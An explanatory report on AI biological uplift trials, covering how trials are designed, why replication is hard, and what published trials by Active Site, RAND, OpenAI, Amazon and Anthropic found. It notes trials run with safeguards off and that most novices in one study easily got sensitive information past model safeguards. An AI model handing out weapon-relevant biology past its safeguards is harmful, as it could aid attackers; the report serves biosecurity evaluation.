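# Confidential multi-team replication of AI biological uplift studies

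## What an uplift trial is and what repeating one involves

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance at a task. The organizers divide volunteers into two groups, give one group an AI model, leave the other with the tools people would use anyway (usually the internet without AI), and compare the results. The uplift is how much better the AI group performs. Researchers have run such trials in programming, law and medicine. In biology, the worry is that a model good at explaining laboratory work might also help an untrained person work towards a biological weapon.

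Testing a model alone does not show what people can do with it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Whether a beginner with o3 could do anything new at a laboratory bench remained unknown.

The results of uplift trials matter commercially because the large AI developers have published safety policies that tie a model's release to thresholds of dangerous capability, and these trials are one way to tell whether a model has crossed one. The developers, government institutes and contractors that run the trials withhold much of the method and data, so a second team would usually need access to secrets to check a result.

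### One trial from start to finish

The organizers first decide whose uplift to measure. They cannot recruit real attackers, so they use stand-ins. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were bachelor's students in science and engineering, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by Active Site, which ran the trial. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights set a minimum level of training as well as a maximum. For the biological part of their trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), they wanted people who had passed at least one college course in the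 field but had not finished a degree in it. Across all four weapon types, they invited more than 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable entries. Limits on training and experience make uplift easier to detect, because people who would fail with any help, or succeed with none, shrink the measured difference between the groups.

Participants are then randomly assigned to work with or without the AI. In the Hong trial, an independent statistician ran the assignment with a program that took its randomness from a public government source, so anyone could later verify that nobody had tampered with it. All participants had already completed the same four hours of training in using language models.

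The control condition defines what the comparison group may use, and enforcing it takes more work than one might expect. Hong and colleagues gave participants locked-down laptops and blocked email, chat and every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search engines. Participants could read discussion forums but not post in them. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to some use of AI as a study aid. Excluding them did not change any conclusions.

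The tasks specify little beyond a goal. Active Site's participants had a laboratory, an inventory that included irrelevant supplies, and five objectives: pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a harmless virus, and RNA measurement. Each result had to meet a numerical pass mark, verified by instruments or sequence checks. The trial's endpoint, the outcome the organizers had promised in advance to judge it by, was completion of the middle three objectives.

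Participants know they are using a chatbot, so some of the measured effect may come from what they expect of AI. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 16 people who run uplift trials, lists this among the problems that the usual remedies only partly fix. But graders can be kept from knowing which group a sample came from. In the Hong trial, two couriers with no part in the analysis collected samples under secret codes and mixed the two groups' samples before anyone measured them.

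What comes out at the end is often a risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. Take an invented trial on whether AI helps beginners straighten a bent bicycle wheel. A hundred people take part, fifty in each group, and success means that a gauge shows the wheel running true to within a millimetre. Twenty people succeed with AI and ten without:

risk ratio = (20/50) ÷ (10/50) = 0.40 ÷ 0.20 = 2.0

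The uncertainty around that 2.0 is large. The logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of √(1/20 − 1/50 + 1/10 − 1/50), about 0.33, which gives the ratio a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.04 to 3.8. The data are therefore consistent with anything from almost no uplift to nearly fourfold uplift. Statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a real effect of a given size, is also mediocre. If AI doubled success from 20 to 40 percent, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 60 percent of the time.

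### Wet-lab trials and planning trials

The Hong trial is a wet-lab trial, in which participants do physical laboratory work. In a planning trial, participants only answer questions or write plans.

Gupta and colleagues ran a planning trial with three groups. The first wrote plans with only a search engine, the second had the AI model from the start, and the third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. With this design, they could separate help with writing a plan from scratch, which they call generative uplift, from help with improving a draft, which they call revisionist uplift. Between four and six experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writers had used AI, and an extra grader reviewed the plan when two scores were far apart.

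Their rule for declaring material uplift required the model to raise scores on at least one measure by 10 percent or more of the scale, and the rise had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both conditions had to hold for both generative and revisionist uplift. This strict rule produces few false alarms but misses some real effects, such as when a model greatly helps people write a first draft but doesn't help them improve a finished one.

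Some trials involve neither laboratory work nor a plan. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from non-scientific backgrounds worked through written biology tests over two months, while 47 people with technical training took on programming tasks, typically one each. Even when ten people produce a great many answers, the quirks of one or two can shift the result.

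Planning trials are cheaper, and they can cover stages that no ethics board would let anyone carry out. But their scores record an expert's opinion of whether a plan would work, a limit that Gupta and colleagues call irreducible. A wet-lab trial measures the result with instruments, but participants work with a safe substitute. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they split the workflow into separate tasks. They warn against concluding from their results that participants could carry out a whole project on their own.

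### Why trials use models without safeguards

Commercial models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, screen their inputs and outputs. A safeguards-off model lacks some or all of these protections. Active Site's participants used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the classifiers off.

One reason is that users find ways around safeguards, and a thief who stole the model could remove them. Another is that if the AI group does badly with the public version, the organizers cannot easily tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or refused to provide it. Refusal rates also change over time. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was preparing a cybersecurity trial, saw the same model begin to refuse far more often after an unannounced update.

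A trial run with safeguards off overstates the help an ordinary customer could get. But a developer deciding how much protection a model needs has good reason to measure uplift without safeguards first. Amazon, for example, tested a pre-release model, found material uplift only in the radiological domain, added protections, and tested again.

### Who runs them

Only a model's developer can supply an unreleased version, switch off the filters, or keep a particular version running after the public has moved on to its successor. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can draw on intelligence, much of it classified, about who might attempt an attack and what has stopped such people before. Contractors and research organizations have laboratories and safety approvals, and can recruit and manage a hundred or more volunteers. Signature Science (2026), one such company, says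 it designs ways to test the biological and chemical laboratory uplift of AI models.

Large trials therefore tend to be joint efforts. Active Site's money came partly from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. According to the paper's acknowledgements, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with design and operations, as did people at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. The Amazon employee named there also co-wrote the Gupta paper, and Shen Zhou Hong co-wrote the Paskov study. An interviewee in the Paskov study called the uplift world "still kind of small". This is awkward for replication because many of the people competent to form a second team have already helped the first.

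### Three ways to check a result

Suppose that someone doubts the bicycle result.

A second team could do an exact rerun, a new trial that follows the original protocol as closely as possible. Psychologists call this direct replication. The team recruits another hundred beginners by the same rules, bends the same make of wheel in the same way, and uses the same AI model and the same gauge. If the ratio comes out at 1.1, the first team may have been lucky. But if the original protocol gave the AI group tablets at the workbench while the control group had to walk to a computer across the room, part of the measured uplift came from the tablets. Every exact rerun would repeat this design error, because the bias is built into the protocol.

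In a reanalysis, the second team works through the first team's data afresh instead of running a new trial. It might notice that four people in the control group went home on the first morning and that the first team counted them as failures. Without those four, the control group's success rate is 10 out of 46, the ratio falls to 1.84, and the confidence interval runs from 0.97 to 3.5, which includes 1, the value that means no effect. Both ways of counting are defensible, so organizers ought to choose one beforehand. Hong and colleagues kept everybody in their main analysis, including 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. When those people were excluded, the AI group's lead in cell culture went from just short of statistical significance to significant.

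In an independently designed study, or conceptual replication, the second team keeps the research question but designs the rest of the study itself. It might recruit pensioners, ask them to adjust gears, and have a mechanic grade the work by riding the bicycle. If AI helps again, the tablets cannot explain the result. But there are several possible reasons why AI might not help this time, and the team would have no quick way to tell which is right.

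Terminology varies between fields. The journal Replication Research, in its *Submissions* guidelines, mainly distinguishes "reproductions", which use the same data, from "replications", which use different data. By these definitions, a reanalysis is a reproduction, and both kinds of new trial are replications.

An AI uplift trial is harder to repeat than the bicycle example suggests, because the treatment is a commercial product that its maker keeps changing. During Active Site's eight-week trial, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, and participants got access to both, so even the original trial tested a changing set of models. An exact rerun today would need three developers to bring back their mid-2025 models with the filters off. Even with their help, it would still need volunteers as inexperienced with chatbots as students were in 2025.

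As of early December 2026, no second team seems to have publicly rerun any uplift trial, though a confidential rerun would leave no public trace. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial. Amazon's second round of testing does not count as a rerun either, because it applied the same framework to a changed model, and Gupta and colleagues do not describe it as another team's work.

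SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of the Active Site data is the closest thing to an outside check. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to re-score one intermediate step of the cloning task. Under the original scoring, 56 people in the AI group passed that step. According to the notebooks, only 29 began the hands-on stage with choices that could have worked, so bad advice from the models explains some failures that had looked like clumsiness. The correction is valuable, but the team was not fully independent. Two of the reanalysis's four authors appear in the Hong paper's acknowledgements, one for help with the study and the other for comments on the manuscript.

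### What stays secret, and the cost

A trial can involve three kinds of secret. Some details are hazardous, because a full scoring guide for an attack plan, or the transcript of a participant who did well, could help a malicious reader plan an attack. Others are commercially sensitive, such as the abilities of a model that its developer has not yet announced. Others are classified, so a government institute that bases its scenario on intelligence may be unable to show the scenario even to the developer whose model it is testing.

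Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely ever to be published, for security or proprietary reasons. One interviewee complained that even the reports developers publish on their models often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan. The Active Site trial shows that more openness is possible, at least for harmless tasks. Its organizers registered the protocol in advance and released their analysis code, and an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing before it authorized the paper.

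Without such detail, an outsider cannot tell whether a model gives no help or the trial was too small or poorly done to detect it. Paskov and colleagues point out that a weak or badly reported study may create false confidence or lead to burdensome, unnecessary rules. When Amazon reports that its changed model no longer exceeds the thresholds, the public has only the company's statement and a description of the method.

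Even that fairly open paper gives 527 participants in its text, but the group sizes it lists for the four weapon types add up to 531. The explanation is probably mundane, and anyone with the participant records could find it in minutes. A mistake in how the organizers recruited people or briefed the graders could matter far more without showing up in the published totals.

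## The trials on record and what each found

About ten biological uplift trials have published results, at least as totals. One has a full paper and analysis code, while others are described in a few paragraphs of a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model. The estimates range from no uplift to roughly fourfold, and few of the trials had enough participants to establish whether AI helped at all.

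### The planning trials of 2024

RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each published a planning trial in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, describes RAND's trial. In it, 36 people with varying experience, in twelve teams of three, had up to seven weeks to plan a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and the rest also had one of two chatbots. Experts then scored how feasible the plans were. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly below the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly above, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants used public versions of the chatbots, which repeatedly refused requests, and this may have hidden some uplift.

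OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. In *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*, Patwardhan and colleagues compared answers about the stages of creating a biological threat from people with and without access to GPT-4. The experts had a research version of the model that would answer risky questions. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant.

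Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so both results provide little evidence about present risk. But later planning trials have mostly kept the basic design of an internet-only control group and a panel of graders.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The Active Site trial is the most detailed public test of what novices can do in the lab with AI. Of its 153 participants, 77 had AI and the internet and 76 had the internet alone. Hong and colleagues report that half came from biological fields, so many of these novices knew some biology but were new to lab work. Participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Staff gave them safety training but no instruction in the techniques or the equipment.

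Active Site gives the following success rates for the five tasks. The middle three are the core tasks that made up the endpoint.

| Task | Test of success | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | Accurate and consistent to within 5% | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | Cells still healthy after three transfers | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | Two DNA constructs that match their references | 16% | 18% |
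| Virus production | Enough of a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | Answer within a factor of two of the true value | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | Success in each | 5% | 7% |

In the AI group, four people (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the group without AI. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. One more finisher in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate uplift.

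AI showed the clearest sign of helping in cell culture, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the group without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, just above the conventional 5 percent cut-off for significance. Among the 128 participants who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in success or speed for the other two core tasks or for RNA measurement.

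Because so few people finished, they went on to pool all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned beforehand. The model assigns each participant a level of skill and each task a difficulty, then estimates how much AI changes the chance of success on each task. It also pulls those estimates towards a common average, so that results on one task inform the estimate for another. For the core sequence it gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability, provided that the model is right.)

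The abstract features a different number, 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the predicted gain for a "typical" task of the same family, one that nobody in the trial attempted, rather than the average gain across the five tasks.

The same data give an estimate of 0.79 for the core sequence if one counts finishers, and 1.32 if one models the separate tasks. The finisher count depends on nine people, while the model uses everybody's results in all five tasks, and the AI group did better in four of them. Neither number is a mistake, and both are compatible with no effect. But two honest teams with identical data could report effects in opposite directions, so a disagreement between two trials may come from the analysis rather than the trials themselves.

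Participants with AI also got further through the tasks they failed to finish. Hong and colleagues split cell culture, cloning, virus production and RNA measurement into steps and found a higher completion rate in the AI group at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, all but the last step of cloning. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17, presumably because it counts the steps differently.) The steps within a task are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the fourth, so a few capable people can put their group ahead throughout the task. I would therefore put more weight on a model that accounts for the order of the steps than on the count of 21. That model still favours AI, with probabilities between 81 and 96 percent depending on the task.

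The chat transcripts help explain why cloning went badly. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but cloning required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific materials. The models often got both wrong. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the control group, but they requested the right ones about equally often. SecureBio and RAND later examined the same question in a reanalysis.

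How people used the models may matter as much as what the models could do. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better at cell culture than light ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped.

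The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

Few other trials have put novices in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues cite three: one by Anthropic, one reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, and one at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They describe these earlier trials as short, limited to ten people or fewer, or both.

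*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the Los Alamos pilot. The researchers recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and randomly assigned five of them to use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. Participants did a routine procedure, getting bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a harmless protein. It took about three days, and an instrument tested whether the protein was present.

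On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. That is a threefold difference, but if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, the paper gives totals of four out of five with AI and three out of five without. However, its text describes only two successes in the control group, one on each attempt, which would make that group's success rate 40 percent rather than 60.

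Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates of both groups are hard to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy to reveal much uplift, since most of the control group could finish it with that help. They argue that trials of this kind should stop aiming for statistical significance and focus on how AI helps or hinders people. They observed, for example, that an earlier version of the chatbot, which could handle video and audio, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model avoided this problem, but some users said its long answers slowed them down.

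### A fourfold gain on written tests

The largest reported uplift comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in which novices with AI were overall 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants worked through eight sets of written and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The ten non-scientists alternated between working with and without AI, so each served as their own comparison, while the 47 people with technical training each worked in only one condition.

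It is unclear what the 4.16 measures. The paper describes a roughly fourfold rise on one test as the most extreme case, and an ordinary average across the tests could hardly be as large as the biggest gain on any of them. The figure may be an odds ratio, which many statistical models produce. If accuracy rises from 20 to 50 percent, the success rate is 2.5 times as high, but the odds rise fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. Anyone comparing this result with a risk ratio from another trial would need to know which kind of ratio it is.

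The direction of the effect is much less doubtful. Novices with AI did significantly better than those without it on nearly all the tasks, and beat biology experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, so the comparison does not show how novices would do against experts who could. On one task the organizers gave the novices the key research paper, which probably narrowed the gap between the conditions. Participants also knew which condition they were in, and a few found questions from two of the public tests online, which could have widened the gap.

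The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Most participants (89.6 percent) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Apart from Amazon's 527-person trial, which Gupta and colleagues describe, most of the recent planning trials with published results come from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, which include OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It omits OpenAI's 2024 study, presumably because that study was too old.

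One trial tested Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus Claude with its safeguards off. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed scoring guide. Anthropic reported that the AI group scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. A plan that scores 2.53 times as high is not necessarily 2.53 times as likely to work, because one missing step can ruin a plan that scores well on everything else. Although the groups were small, the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter protections, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

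Anthropic then moved to more expert participants and a harder task. For Claude Opus 4.5, it asked biologists with doctorate-level training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, and reported an uplift of 1.97 times. It repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, giving participants 16 hours. Anthropic describes a scoring guide with 96 points and 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for the ten people with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, however, and the group's average was well above the 1.8 failures that Anthropic had set as its threshold for notable capability.

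The model produced five more protocols without a human, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures. The trial had 28 biologists, but some retellings give the number as 33 because they count these five runs as people.

Second-hand accounts also differ on the scores. In one, participants scored 0.64 of the available marks with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. In another, the internet-only score is 0.27. One account may have used the wrong control group, because Anthropic shows the new trial alongside the earlier Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own internet-only group of eleven people. The uplift is about 1.7 times if the internet-only score was 0.37 and 2.4 times if it was 0.27.

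In a separate trial, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to develop plans for a catastrophic biological event. Outside experts who graded the plans found none that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to succeed. They judged the results similar to those for earlier models.

### The system cards of late 2026

Anthropic's more recent exercises rely less on control groups and more on people's estimates of what they could have done without AI. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, five teams of three non-experts developed catastrophic scenarios. Anthropic reports that the teams rated their own uplift as moderate to high at most stages, though every plan had critical gaps.

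The same system card describes a defensive exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With only six teams, though, chance alone would put generalists in both of the top two places one time in five.

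Anthropic repeated the crop exercise in September with Claude Mythos 5.1, this time with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. The specialists did slightly better, although Anthropic says the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. This is one of the few cases in which a developer has repeated a task and published both results. The model had changed, so it was not an exact rerun. Every team had AI both times, so neither round could measure uplift directly.

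Graders of the June exercise estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In September, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from November's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another thought the task could not be done within 16 hours without the model. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model falls short of its higher biological risk threshold, but he doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

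Such estimates are weak evidence of uplift. In the Active Site trial, the control group grew more confident that AI would have helped them, while participants who had AI grew less impressed with it.

There may also be fewer uplift trials in future, since Anthropic says in the September card that it may skip them for models that do not push the frontier, because they are unlikely to change its assessment. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described results only modestly different from those for Mythos 5.1. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about that model but objects that the conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had asked any third party to check its biological and chemical findings before release. They want an outside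 assessor to see all the unpublished data and then report publicly on the risk.

### The results side by side

| Trial | Participants | Control group | Task and time | Grading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people in 12 teams | Internet only | Attack plan, up to 7 weeks | Expert scores | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet only | Written answers on threat creation | Scores out of 10 | Accuracy up 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students), not significant |
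| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | Internet only | Acquisition plan, up to 2 days | Deloitte, with a scoring guide | Scores 2.53 times as high |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory employees new to the bench | Internet only | One bench task, about 3 days | Instrument | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without, on first attempt |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | Five bench tasks, 8 weeks | Instruments and sequence checks, blind to group | Core tasks: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
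| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Internet only | Eight sets of written and programming tasks, up to 13 hours | Test scores | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 biologists | Internet only | Virus protocol, 16 hours over 4 days | Scoring guide | Uplift of 1.97 times |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 28 biologists | Internet only, plus a group with an older model | Virus protocol, 16 hours over 3 days | Scoring guide with 18 critical failures | 4.3 failures, against 6.6 with the older model |
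| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 5 teams of 3 non-experts | None reported for biology | Catastrophic scenario | Self-rated uplift, plus a check for critical gaps | Moderate to high uplift, no plan without critical gaps |

### Pairs that seem to disagree

The results of the Active Site trial and the written tests differ most sharply. The estimate for a typical task is 1.42 in the Active Site trial and 4.16 in the written tests. The intervals narrowly miss overlapping, with the first ending at 2.62 and the second beginning at 2.63. Novices in both had access to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in model generation cannot be the main explanation.

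The Los Alamos and Active Site results may not conflict, although they also look far apart. The Los Alamos AI group had three times as many successes as its control group, while Active Site's AI group had slightly fewer than its control group. The formula from the bicycle example gives the Los Alamos ratio a confidence interval from about 0.45 to 20, although the formula is unreliable for such tiny groups. That range includes Active Site's result, and runs from a substantial drop in successes with AI to an enormous increase.

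In trials of attack planning, RAND found no significant difference in 2024, while Anthropic reported scores two and a half times as high a year later. Anthropic's two trials of Mythos Preview also had different results, although both used similarly trained biologists. One showed a clear improvement over an older model, and the other showed results in line with previous generations.

The oddest pair of results comes from the virus protocol task, in which people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures and people using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6. Both groups had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over three.

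## Making participants, controls, tasks and grading comparable

The results of Anthropic's two virus-protocol trials are hard to compare, even though both trials used similar biologists and gave them the same number of hours. Trials by different organizations differ much more in whom they recruit, which tools they allow the control group, which tasks they set, and how they grade them. Each of these choices can change the measured uplift even if the model stays the same.

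### Who counts as a novice

The two-week limit that Hong and colleagues set for the Active Site trial applied only to laboratory work, so applicants could have taken any number of courses. Gupta and colleagues set Amazon's limits mainly by coursework. Participants needed a college course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics (anatomy, nutrition and ecology did not count) and could not have finished a biology degree. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* relied on self-reported backgrounds and accepted people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

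So a biology graduate who has never worked in a laboratory counts as a novice under Active Site's rules but is overqualified under Amazon's. A historian who has never taken a biology course could also join only Active Site's trial, while a biology student who spent last summer growing cells could join only Amazon's.

Amazon reasons that people with no training could not act on a model's advice, while experts could do harm without it. That is plausible, but there is little evidence on how much these limits matter. Hong and colleagues tested whether earlier biology experience changed the benefit of AI in cell culture and found no significant effect, though a trial of 153 people would detect only a large difference. General ability may also matter, since people in their control group with higher scores on a nonverbal reasoning test were significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. None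 of the three definitions mentions reasoning ability, so two teams could follow the same recruitment rules in different cities and get quite different success rates.

Participants also vary in how well they use AI. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner with chatbots would probably show little uplift, but the same person might succeed after six months of practice. The written tests give an idea of how much available help people fail to use. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 percent, while novices who could consult AI averaged 25 percent. However, a model's own score is not a reliable ceiling for people using AI, since novices with AI scored 28 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields, while the best model alone scored 21 percent.

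Active Site gave everyone the same short course in using AI. Amazon instead tried to spread experienced AI users evenly across its groups. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), favours training both groups, because a course for the AI group alone might also teach its members some biology.

How much training to give participants depends on the question the trial is meant to answer. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people confuse users' current performance with AI and the performance they would reach after a few years of practice. A trial with untrained users measures current performance. A developer about to release a model also needs to know how well users would do after that practice, especially if it cannot withdraw the model.

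### What "internet only" means

For the trials published in January 2024, keeping the control group away from chatbots was more or less enough to keep it from getting AI help. Search engines now answer many questions with AI summaries, and a growing share of web pages are AI-written. Active Site blocked the summaries on its laptops and network. The organizers of the written tests told participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out. Amazon's control group had "a traditional search engine", but Gupta and colleagues do not explain how they kept AI answers out of it. None of these measures removes AI-written pages from the results.

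McCaslin and colleagues report that Anthropic has described its control condition as 2023-level online resources. They point out that the internet has changed since then, so organizers have to approximate the 2023 version by blocking sites and search engines, and two teams may well block different ones.

In some trials, the comparison group also uses AI. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an uplift trial with 20 participants in which the comparison group used another model, Kimi K3. This comparison makes sense for Beam, which anyone can download, because it shows what the release adds to the tools people already have. But the result is not directly comparable with results from trials in which the comparison group had only the internet.

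Suppose 20 percent of people succeed at some task with a new model, 18 percent with a rival's model, 16 percent with a search engine that gives AI summaries, and 10 percent with a search engine that doesn't. The new model's uplift can correctly be reported as 1.1, 1.25 or 2.0, depending on which of the other three is the control condition.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, which a trial needs to measure an effect, from the baseline, which is the reference point for comparing effects between trials or over time. One interviewee worried about a "boiling frog" problem. If each of six successive models raises the success rate by 15 percent over the previous one, no single comparison looks alarming, but the sixth model's users succeed 2.3 times as often as people did at the start.

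Control participants can also use AI when they are not supposed to. Another interviewee observed that getting access to AI is much easier than obtaining an experimental drug in a medical trial. If AI would double the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it to full effect, the control group's success rate rises to 12.5 percent and the measured ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.6. If one person in 20 does so, the ratio is still 1.9. Roughly that share admitted some AI use at Active Site, though the true share could be higher.

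Active Site put its two groups in separate rooms. The platform for the written tests recorded every use of AI, but the organizers could not rule out use elsewhere. They argued that most participants in the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. By the same logic, those participants had less reason to try as hard as a determined attacker would. McCaslin and colleagues recommend using bonuses to motivate participants, but warn that bonuses also tempt the control group to cheat. Some practitioners in the Paskov study suggest an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and the organizers can exclude their data.

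### Bench work, test questions and written plans

A test question measures whether someone can find or work out an answer. Writing a plan also requires deciding which questions need answering. At the bench, even a perfect plan can fail because of poor technique. AI could help a lot with answering questions and very little with bench technique, so a large uplift on written questions is compatible with a small one in the laboratory. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues consulted called purely written tasks "highly dubious" as a stand-in for a real threat.

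Small differences within one type of task can matter just as much. In seven of the eight sets of written tests, novices with AI did better than those without it. The exception was the long virology task for which everyone had the key research paper, where novices with AI scored 53 percent and the control group scored 58. The organizers suspect that having the paper turned the task from a search for the right method, where AI could have helped, into a reading exercise. They had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, so the cause is uncertain.

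A task that is too easy or too hard also leaves little room for AI to make a visible difference. The Los Alamos task was easy enough that much of the control group could finish it with help. The task in the Beam trial was so hard that eight of the ten people in one group and nine of the ten in the other scored zero for their plans.

A plan's score also depends on how graders treat early mistakes. Amazon told its graders to judge each stage as though all the earlier ones had succeeded, so a plan whose second stage would fail could still earn high marks for its fourth. Anthropic counted critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure, so the same plan could score badly under its rules.

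### Instruments and experts

An instrument measures a sample the same way whoever prepared it, but people still choose the pass mark. After the Active Site trial ended, and before anyone knew which group had done better, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the amount of starting material they had supplied made the original target unrealistic. The change was reasonable and they disclosed it, but a second team that used the original pass mark might report fewer successes from identical work.

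Expert graders who aren't told which plans involved AI may still be able to guess. In the written-test trial, answers from people with AI were about 38 words longer on average and more often laid out as step-by-step lists. Amazon's staff removed direct giveaways such as "the LLM told me" before plans went to the graders, but that would not hide a chatbot's style. A simple check is to ask graders which group they think each plan came from and compare their guesses with chance.

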